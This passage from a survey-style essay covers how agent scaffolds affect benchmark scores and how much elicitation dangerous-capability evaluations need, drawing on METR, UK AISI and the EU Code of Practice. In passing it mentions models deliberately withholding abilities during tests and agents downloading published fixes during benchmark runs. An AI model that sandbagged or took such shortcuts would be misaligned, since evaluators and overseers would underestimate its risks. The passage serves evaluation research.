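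The 13 points can be divided between model and scaffold only because one model, A, was tested in both scaffolds. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) does not report a scaffold effect from its main equation because all the runs in that analysis used one scaffold. The estimated 3-point lead is also noisier than the scores it comes from. It combines four scores, so if each has a standard error of 1.5 points, the lead has a standard error of 3.

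In *Harbor Adapters*, the link is Terminus-2, a general scaffold from the Terminal-Bench team. Every model ran in Terminus-2 and in a scaffold made by its own developer, such as Codex or Claude Code. No model ran in both Codex and Claude Code, so the only way to compare these two with the equation is to compare how much the GPT models gained in Codex over Terminus-2 with how much the Claude models gained in Claude Code. This assumes that a Claude model would gain as much from Codex as a GPT model does.

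Terminal-Bench has the same link, because its own team runs every model in Terminus 2. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) used results for 38 models in 112 model-scaffold combinations to estimate separate abilities for models and scaffolds. Its model estimates correlated at 0.974 with estimates from the Terminus 2 runs alone. The average model had been tested in only about three scaffolds, one of them Terminus 2, so the two sets of estimates share much of their data and the correlation is weaker support than it looks.

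### How interaction spoils the split

The equation goes wrong when a scaffold helps one model more than another. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists official Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for two models in two scaffolds:

| | Terminus-2 | Terminus-Kira |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5% | 74.8% |

Terminus-Kira adds 11.8 points to Opus's score and 6.3 to Gemini's. In the equation, the scaffold effect would be the average of these, about 9 points, and Gemini's lead would be about 3. The four scores calculated from those values differ from the actual scores by only 1.4 points each.

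The errors are larger when a score is missing. If nobody had run Opus in Terminus-Kira, the equation would have added Gemini's gain to Opus's Terminus-2 score and predicted 69.2%, which is 5.5 points too low. It would also have given Gemini a 5.6-point lead in Terminus-Kira, where the two models are tied. The 5.5 points are about five tasks, so some of the interaction may be chance. But Terminus-Kira's makers tuned it for Opus 4.6, which would make Opus gain more from it than Gemini does.

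The model-scaffold pairs missing from a leaderboard are not a random selection either, because a team that builds a scaffold around one model will usually submit that pair and skip the ones that work badly. The equation's estimate of the scaffold's effect then includes a gain that other models might not get.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) separates variation due to the model, the scaffold, their interaction, and differences between repeated runs of the same model-scaffold pair. With only one run per pair, the interaction can't be distinguished from run-to-run differences. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the ranking of scaffolds changes between models and between benchmarks, so even a well-measured scaffold effect may not hold for other models or benchmarks.

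### Small differences between finished products

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
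| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and only that largest difference came close to statistical significance. Token use differed by a factor of about 40, which Vats and Golev consider the more important result for anyone paying for an agent.

The factor of 40 is probably far too high. Goose's figures work out to about 13,000 tokens per task, or 500 to 750 for each of its 18 to 25 turns. Each turn should include the instructions, the tool descriptions and the history so far, which would normally take thousands of tokens. Goose reports only a single total, which probably leaves out most of the input the model received. Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting are one likely cause of the gap, but maintain that the ratio is sound. The factor between OpenHands-SDK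 and OpenCode, whose tokens they counted in the same way, is 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax.

In a larger study, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, and four attempted another 445. Liu and Han also repeated some runs with nothing changed, to measure how much of the difference between scaffolds could be run-to-run variation.

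On the hard problems, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run. Switching the model changed 26%. Averaged over the seven models, the three scaffolds scored within 1.5 points of each other, and all the differences between them were compatible with zero. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much fixed text with every step.

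Some scaffolds did score differently with the same model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 percentage points lower on the 445 problems than the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard problems. The cost gap between scaffolds also depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much for GLM-5.3-Flash.

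Liu and Han had to discard their early runs, in which the agents could use the internet. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent had downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Someone comparing scaffolds with different web access could easily mistake the effect of such downloads for a difference in programming ability.

### Why the estimates disagree

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. Vats and Golev's 95% interval for the difference between MiniMax's scores in Goose and OpenCode runs from 0 to 18 points, so the effect could be negligible or large. Liu and Han calculate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a study would detect a 5-point difference 80% of the time.

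Larger studies also disagree, which small samples can't explain. In *Harbor Adapters*, which covers 6,627 tasks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of scaffold effects. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the reverse in an experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench problems. Scaffold effects were very small in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organise scattered information, and in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), which uses research tasks.

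| Study | Difference between models | Difference between scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.5 to 5 points | 8.5 to 13 points |
| Vats and Golev | 4 to 10 points | 2 to 8 points |
| *Harbor Adapters* | 45 points | 9 points |
| *InfoOrgBench* | 27 points | 1.3 points |
| *Act As a Real Researcher* | 15 points | 2.5 points |

Much of this pattern comes from which models each study tested. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked three models with similar positions on a coding leaderboard, while *Harbor Adapters* tested models ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. Including a very weak model can make the choice of model appear to matter more.

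Zhang and colleagues report that the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. The variance between models may be mostly noise. A task with success chance p changes its outcome between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). If 10% of tasks change, a rate within the range Liu and Han measured, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.05. A score averaged over two runs of 100 tasks then has a variance of 0.05/200, or a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The scores of three equally good models would have a variance of about 1.7 squared points by chance, compared with the 2.4 that Zhang and colleagues measured. Their three models also changed order in six of nine comparisons, which is unsurprising for models that are nearly tied.

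The kinds of scaffold differed just as much. Zhang and colleagues' weakest one had no way to shorten a long history, retry a failed tool call or check its work, and their strongest had all three. Liu and Han compared finished products, which shows what a user gains by switching between them. Measuring what individual parts are worth involves removing them. On Terminal-Bench, several teams compete by optimising scaffolds for that benchmark, so *How good is your harness?* may be right about its leaderboard and still overstate what most users would gain from a different scaffold.

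A faulty connection between scaffold and benchmark can also look like a scaffold effect. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Time limits can have a similar effect, as in the first section's example of Codex and Terminus-2.

### Scaffolds that lower the score

Giving a model more tools often lowers its performance, even though it can ignore them. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tested reasoning over long inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol found unusual memos in a collection with 44% accuracy when it received the input directly, 10% in OpenCode and 100% in mini-SWE-agent. On a task that required finding equivalent programs, OpenCode lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 44% to 0%. Weaker models usually gained more from scaffolding. GLM-5.3 rose from 9.5% overall to 42.5% in its best scaffold, while GPT-5.6 Sol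 rose from 60% to 68%.

Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, written skills and specialist agents in stages, without removing anything or changing the model, and tests whether the agent still does well on tasks it could handle earlier. The worst drop in performance on those tasks was 34.7%, which occurred when specialist agents were added. A larger set of tools gives the model more wrong choices, and specialist agents require it to delegate and coordinate. Zhang and colleagues cite the software company Vercel, which raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to 2.

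Since a user can usually remove extra tools, an evaluator who tests only the fullest version of a scaffold may underestimate the model.

### Models trained for one scaffold

A model can also learn to depend on a scaffold. Shibaev and colleagues asked models to write the missing body of a Django method, given the method's description and the rest of the file. They compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with SWE-agent-LM-7B, a version fine-tuned on recordings of an agent working in the SWE-agent scaffold.

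| Model | No scaffold | In SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |

The original model leads by 47 points without a scaffold and trails by 24.5 points with one. Because of this interaction of more than 71 points, the scores can't be described as the sum of a model effect and a scaffold effect. The original model wrote more than half of the methods without the scaffold, so its 0% with the scaffold doesn't show that it can't write them. It probably could not operate SWE-agent. The fine-tuned model scored 5.9% without the scaffold partly because it failed to follow the prompt's instructions.

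Fine-tuning raised the model's SWE-bench score from 1.8% to 15.2%, but some of the gain may be skill at using the scaffold rather than better programming. Such training doesn't always damage performance without a scaffold. R2EGym-7B-Agent, fine-tuned from the same model on similar recordings, scored 54.9% on the Django task without one.

Large general-purpose models seem to depend less on their developers' scaffolds. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold than in the other three.

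*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Harbor Adapters*, found that two models did much worse in their own developers' scaffolds than in Claude Code. In each of the 60 tasks, the agent must find an input that makes a real C or C++ program take a particular path through its code. The agent can run a checker that reports how close an input came.

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Developer's own scaffold |
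|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% (Kimi Code) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% (Qwen Coder) |

The five models averaged 33.0% in Claude Code and 7.2% in Terminus 2. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code but lost to it in Terminus 2. *SWE-Test* ran each pairing of model and scaffold only once per task, but chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 30% to zero. None of the models comes from Anthropic, but their developers may have trained them to work in Claude Code because so many programmers use it. That would make Claude Code a less neutral choice than it appears, though the study doesn't test whether such training took place.

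These differences are far larger than those Liu and Han found for finished products on SWE-bench, possibly because *SWE-Test* rewards long cycles of trying an input, reading the checker's report and adjusting. The checker raised the average score across seven models from 19.3% to 36.4% in Claude Code, but only from 3.2% to 7.2% in Terminus 2.

### Disclose, fix or maximise

Zhang and colleagues propose that every result come with a "Harness Card" that describes the scaffold in seven parts, including its tools, budget, handling of context and checks on the answer. For comparisons between models, they recommend either a single shared scaffold or a grid of at least two models and two scaffolds with everything else held constant. Liu and Han would also repeat the run for each model-scaffold pair to show how much results differ by chance.

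Disclosing the scaffold takes little effort and would have exposed the mixed columns in Moonshot's comparison, but it doesn't make two entries comparable. A reader who learns that one model ran in Codex and another in Claude Code still can't tell whether the models or the scaffolds caused the difference in scores. A company may also refuse to publish the details of a commercial scaffold.

Testing models in the same scaffold allows a direct comparison between them. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks this way, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. For most benchmarks they used a scaffold designed for that kind of task, and for three they also used a general one. Before this project, researchers had tested four or more of the models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

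Zhang and colleagues quote results from this leaderboard for a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Claude leads by 22 points in both, but the general scaffold would badly underestimate what each model can do. The gap between models isn't always so stable, since o4-mini lost nearly 48 points when moved from SWE-agent to the general scaffold.

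The main objection to a shared scaffold is that it favours models trained for it. In the Django experiment, the choice between SWE-agent and no scaffold would have decided which model ranked first. Zhang and colleagues accept that any standard scaffold contains design choices that suit some models better than others. The evidence is less stark for large general-purpose models, but *SWE-Test* shows that a shared scaffold can still reverse their ranking.

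Models can be treated differently even when they use the same scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found that the software connecting their scaffolds to different companies' models did not at first support GPT-5's reasoning. They also excluded one scaffold after finding that it leaked test data to the agent.

Reporting each model's best score comes closest to Cap(m, b, U), and it avoids penalising a model for a scaffold that no sensible user would choose. In the Django experiment, it would give 52.9% for the original model and 24.5% for the fine-tuned one, which fairly describes how well a user could get each to write the methods. However, the best of many noisy scores is too high on average, and a developer may try twenty scaffolds for its own model and two for a competitor's. Evaluators can reduce both problems by trying the same scaffolds with every model, choosing each model's best scaffold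 on half the tasks, and reporting its score with that scaffold on the other half.

*Harbor Adapters* combined two of these approaches by running each model in both Terminus-2 and its developer's scaffold. The Terminus-2 runs allow comparisons between models, and the other runs show how much lower a model scores in Terminus-2 than in its developer's scaffold. Doing this three times on 54 benchmarks cost more than $300,000 in computing. The team has since released a set of 82 tasks that costs much less to run.

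## How much elicitation a dangerous-capability evaluation needs

Dangerous-capability evaluations cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the ability to carry out long tasks without human oversight. A developer can decide in advance what score would require stronger safeguards and compare each new model with that threshold. If a test underestimates a model's ability to help someone break into a power company's network, for example, the developer may release the model without the safeguards it needs. This error is more serious than underestimating a model on a coding leaderboard, which only lowers its rank by a few places.

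Let T be the threshold. In the notation of the first section, the comparison gives false reassurance when

S(m, s, b) < T ≤ Cap(m, b, U),

where U is the attacker. The tested scaffold keeps the model below the threshold, but a better one, which the attacker could build, would take it above. The opposite mistake, overrating a harmless model, leads to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release. That is costly too, but it is easier to catch, because evaluators can read the successful runs and check whether they are genuine. They can't read the success that a better scaffold would have produced.

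An evaluator can allow for this by adding a safety margin g to the score and clearing the model only if S(m, s, b) + g < T. The margin has to be at least as large as the elicitation gap, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators therefore need to shrink the gap by improving the scaffold, then estimate what remains.

### Failures that more work would fix

In March 2024, METR published the first detailed guidelines for doing both. The aim was to estimate what a model could do with moderate further effort, without the evaluator having to do all of that work first.

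METR gave three reasons for looking beyond a model's default performance. Someone who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can fine-tune it. If many people use a model, some will try prompts and tools that the evaluator never considered. A developer could also train a model to fail the specific tasks in the test while it keeps most of the underlying ability.

Under the guidelines, evaluators tune the scaffold on a development set and take the final score from a separate test set. They start with basic fine-tuning and the best scaffold available, which must at least let the model reason, use a command line and manage a long history. They then read the failed runs and sort the causes into three types.

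| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task's instructions | Fixes it and reruns the task, patches it and continues, or counts the run as a success |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or accepts it after trying to fix it on the development set |
| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Accepts it after trying to fix it on the development set |

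A spurious failure has a simple fix that works on almost any task, while the fix for a trade-off helps on some tasks and hurts performance on others. Evaluators can stop tuning once they have dealt with every spurious failure and the five most important causes of failure, even if new types of failure keep appearing.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks, and 15 of its 60 failures are spurious. Counting those 15 as successes gives a score of 55%. The evaluator could instead fix the bugs and rerun the 15 tasks. If the model solves them at the same rate as the other 85 (40 of 85, or 47%), it gains about 7 successes and scores 47%. The guidelines allow either method. The first probably overrates the model, but it avoids rerunning the tasks and is more cautious.

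The difficult step is deciding whether a failure is real. When a model fails because it lacks a fact, METR's rule is to call the failure spurious if adding the same text to every prompt would supply that fact. Failures caused by Blender's renamed settings would be spurious under this rule, because one list of those settings would serve all 212 tasks in 3DCodeBench. Failures caused by the new library functions in NovelAPIBench would not, because each task needs a different page of documentation. Yet a model that solved almost none of those tasks from memory solved 51% once its scaffold could search the documentation. METR also tells evaluators to provide appropriate tools, so a careful evaluator might have added the search, but a failure will look real to one who hasn't thought of the right tool.

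Experts can wrongly rule out a capability. Sharma and Chopra judged that no amount of iteration would let models handle decimal numbers in Brainfuck, but three months later agents did so in their own group's tests.

The guidelines include several checks on the evaluator. A third party can read the transcripts and confirm that each remaining failure is categorized correctly. Excluding or rerunning faulty runs should never lower the total, since a developer could otherwise use exclusions and reruns to make a model look safer. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting.

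Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR suggested checking these declarations later by asking another team to try to beat the score and comparing the projection with what agents later achieve. METR gave no formula for the margin, had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

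### METR's time horizons as lower bounds

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the shorter version of this procedure that METR now uses. Staff use a small development set to choose a scaffold, fix spurious failures, and run the agent six times on every task in a larger test set. They then look for cheating and check that the agent had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model. The published steps don't include a safety margin.

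METR instead relies on a caveat. According to Starace, its time-horizon paper describes the results as reasonable lower bounds and acknowledges that proper elicitation can make a very large difference. The team spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and put less effort into the rest. All the results may be lower bounds, but some are probably much closer to the model's true capability than others, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

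In February, METR (2026) tested whether commercial coding agents would elicit more capability from models than its own two scaffolds, the ReAct loop and Triframe. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. Before each step, Triframe asks the model for advice, generates several possible actions, has the model rate them, and carries out only the highest-rated one.

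Neither commercial product was clearly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeated the comparisons on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them and Codex in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the estimate.

Some of the failures of Claude Code and Codex would count as spurious under METR's guidelines. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. The scoring software also rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them. Both products normally work with a person who checks in on them, so they may be less suited to a test without one.

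The comparison suggests that METR's scaffolds weren't missing a large, easy gain that programmers already had, but it covers only two models and can't rule out better scaffolds that nobody has built. The measurements are also imprecise, so a moderate improvement from a scaffold could easily go unnoticed. METR (2026) noted in January that the error bars on a time horizon were historically about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for Opus 4.5, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

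### One model at 33% and 62%

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gap. They ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and capped each run at 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified problems in this scaffold. The same model solved 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it.

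An evaluator using the simple scaffold would have missed nearly half of what the model could achieve. But the better scaffold probably used more computation, and such scaffolds often have prompts written for this benchmark, with separate ones for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. Some of the 29-point difference may come from extra attempts, and some may come from tuning that wouldn't help with other tasks.

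Pimpale and colleagues predicted in February 2025 that the best model in a simple scaffold would solve 54% of the tasks by January 2026. A better scaffold had already taken an existing model past that level. By this forecast, the change of scaffold was equivalent to about a year or more of progress in models.

A rough calculation also shows what such a gap would do to a time horizon. METR fits a curve to each agent's results, which has approximately the form

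p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

p(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a human expert time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. If a better scaffold multiplies the odds by r on every task, the horizon grows by a factor of r^(1/β).

METR's 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. Going from 33% to 62.2% multiplies the odds of success by 3.3, so the same improvement in odds on METR's tasks would roughly quadruple the horizon. METR found no gain close to this when it compared scaffolds, probably because its default scaffolds were already more than minimal.

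For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a smaller gap, with scores of 55% for simple scaffolds and 66% for the best. They suggest that people had put far less effort into scaffolds for Cybench. Published scores for a dangerous skill may lie close together because fewer people have tried to raise them, so an evaluator should be careful about using a narrow gap to justify a small safety margin.

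### The claim of five to twenty times more compute

The first section mentioned UK AISI's statement that elicitation can match the gains from five to twenty times more training compute. The statement probably comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, December 2023), which gives the same figures. That paper predates the first widely used reasoning models.

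To compare techniques tested on different benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues took a model trained with compute C, measured its score with the technique, and estimated the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the same score without it. The ratio C′/C is the technique's compute-equivalent gain. Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

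Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques improved performance as much as using over 5 times more compute would, and some as much as using over 20 times more. These are minimum estimates for particular benchmarks, so they don't give a range of 5 to 20. A technique can be worth 20 times more compute on arithmetic and nothing on other tasks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate.

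The paper has even less data on scaffolds in the usual sense. It examined three scaffolding techniques but found enough data to measure only one, an agent with a gain of more than 10 on the HumanEval programming problems. That agent used about 80 times as much computation per problem as the basic prompt it was compared with. Later tests on Python problems showed that extra attempts can account for much of such a gain.

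Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so adding these techniques probably gains less now than it did in 2023. The paper also argued that many people could raise a model's capability after its release, since fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and this argument has held up better. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. The buffer has to cover techniques invented after the test as well as those the evaluator failed to try.

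### Attackers of different skill

UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot before the main experiment. They check that no test material has leaked into the tuning data. They also fix glaring failures, confirm that the model uses its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help.

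The institute's researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones. This saves colleagues from repeating the failures and lets readers judge the final score. Luck alone can make the best of ten equally good scaffolds look better than it is, as calculated in the first section, and a reader who sees only the best scaffold's result can't correct for this.

NAAIMES suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators look closely at two to five tasks, tune on 70% to 80%, and keep 20% to 30% for the final score. This works poorly for small sets of tasks. A set of 40 would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, and if a model solved half of 12 tasks, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points. Holding tasks back prevents overfitting, but with so few of them, the safety margin would also have to cover a lot of random error in the score.

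Elicitation can also represent particular attackers. UK AISI notes that attackers differ in their skill at building scaffolds, knowledge of the subject, and computing budget. Its earlier report, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes how evaluators can represent an inexperienced attacker with prompts taken from recorded conversations between inexperienced people and AI systems. For a skilled and well-funded attacker, they use more specialised elicitation.

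Attackers differ in the set of scaffolds they could use, Σ(U), and in their budget, b (using the notation of the first section). An expert can build anything a novice can, so if a strong team fails to get a dangerous result from the model, novices would probably fail too. If the team succeeds, the evaluator still has to test weaker scaffolds to find out how many people could do the same.

The novice's set can grow quickly. In the Brainfuck experiments, a small library taken mostly from a stronger model's work let Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve most of the problems. If a skilled person publishes something similar for cyberattacks, everyone who downloads it gains much of the benefit. The AI Security Institute lists the release of new agent software among the events that could justify retesting a model.

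The institute also described three tiers of testing, designed to save time. Automated tests come first and take a few days. Worrying or surprising results lead to one or two weeks of manual work on elicitation and then, if necessary, to several weeks with outside experts or human volunteers. The first tier has the least elicitation but decides whether the others happen, so a model that needs a better scaffold to show a dangerous ability could raise no concern in the first tier and never be tested with one. A lower threshold for further testing would reduce this risk. The institute called the relation between the tiers an open scientific question and said it was still a long way from being able to claim that its tests elicit as much capability as a motivated attacker could.

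### As hard as possible, a stated attacker, or the product

Evaluators could try to elicit as much capability as they can, because an attacker needs only one method that works and a company can't take back a model once someone has copied it. Thorough elicitation is also the best protection against a model that withholds its abilities during a test, since *The Elicitation Game* (2025) found that fine-tuning recovered a deliberately hidden coding ability that prompting could not.

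However, this approach has no natural stopping point, and the evaluation can end up measuring the evaluators' skill instead of the model's. Given enough time, a team of experts could write most of an attack into the scaffold and leave the model to fill in a few steps. METR's rule about the five most important causes of failure sets a practical limit, but the number five is arbitrary.

A second approach is to choose an attacker and a budget in advance and elicit up to that level. NAAIMES similarly says that elicitation should reach the level relevant to the evaluation's purpose, which isn't always the upper limit. This approach produces a claim that others can check, such as "a programmer with no security training and $1,000 of computation could not do this". But the evaluator may choose the wrong attacker, and the claim goes out of date. If the cost of running a model falls tenfold, $1,000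 buys what previously cost $10,000. The claim therefore needs an expiry date and a margin for the attacker's progress before then.

Others prefer to test the product as people will use it, with its actual scaffold and safeguards. This reflects ordinary use most realistically and can catch problems that a test of the bare model misses. In Gringras's study of safety benchmarks, scaffolds had mostly small effects on average, but the effects differed greatly between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, a scaffold that split each question into parts lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

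Changing the answer format mattered more on average than most of the scaffolding. Asking the same questions in open-ended form instead of multiple choice moved measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so the shift is a measurement difference and doesn't show that the models became safer or more dangerous. These benchmarks test how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, so small scaffold effects on them don't suggest that the elicitation gap for a dangerous ability is small.

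Testing only the product can miss dangerous capabilities because an attacker may not use the product. Anyone with direct access to the model can put it in another scaffold, and someone who steals it can remove the safeguards altogether. Product tests are useful for checking whether the safeguards work, but they can't show what the model would do without them.

A high score can also overstate what an attacker would gain. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. An attack program might similarly pass an automatic check but fail against a real target. Passing a test still proves more than failing it, but only about the task tested.

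### What published papers leave out

People who judge how dangerous a model is may also rely on academic papers that report what AI cannot do. *Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Salahshoor, found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For 12,668 of them, it compared the most capable model tested with the best one available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

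The median paper was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The true gap may be smaller, because most papers didn't state when they ran their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

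This gap comes from testing older or cheaper models, so it doesn't measure how much any one of them would improve with better elicitation. Of the 4,766 papers whose full text the audit could analyse, 524 tested a model capable of extended reasoning, and only 111 of those (21.2%) disclosed whether reasoning was on. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a reported failure came from the model or from a setting.

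### What regulators and companies ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes elements of all three approaches. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods", according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. These methods must match the capabilities of potential attackers and the way the developer expects people to use the model. The examples include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and more computation during the test.

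The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the relevant part of the Code, also asks developers to consider the software that others may build around a model and the computation available when it runs. Developers must carry out a full assessment before placing a model on the market. The lighter tests they run at other times don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. This keeps routine testing manageable but, as with UK AISI's first tier, a weak test may fail to trigger a stronger one.

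The Code also calls for safety margins, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the Code, sets the margin according to how uncertain the assessment is. This approach is sensible, but it leaves the developer to judge its own uncertainty. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought public comments on draft voluntary practices until March 2026.

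Developers differ widely in what they disclose about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports on models from 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their elicitation methods, but the institute found no mention of any from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported using versions of their models trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, which makes it less likely that a refusal is mistaken for inability. OpenAI didn't specify which tests used those versions, or for which tests it had adapted the scaffold and prompts.

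The three companies also gave their models different numbers of attempts. Anthropic reported results over five attempts in a virology test, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cybersecurity tests. If a model had a 5% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would score 23% with five attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50. A 50% threshold would therefore be harder to reach at a company that allowed fewer attempts.

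The realistic number of attempts depends on whether the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once whether a program has broken into the target system and can keep trying until one does. But someone with five conflicting answers to a virology question may have no easy way to find out which is right.
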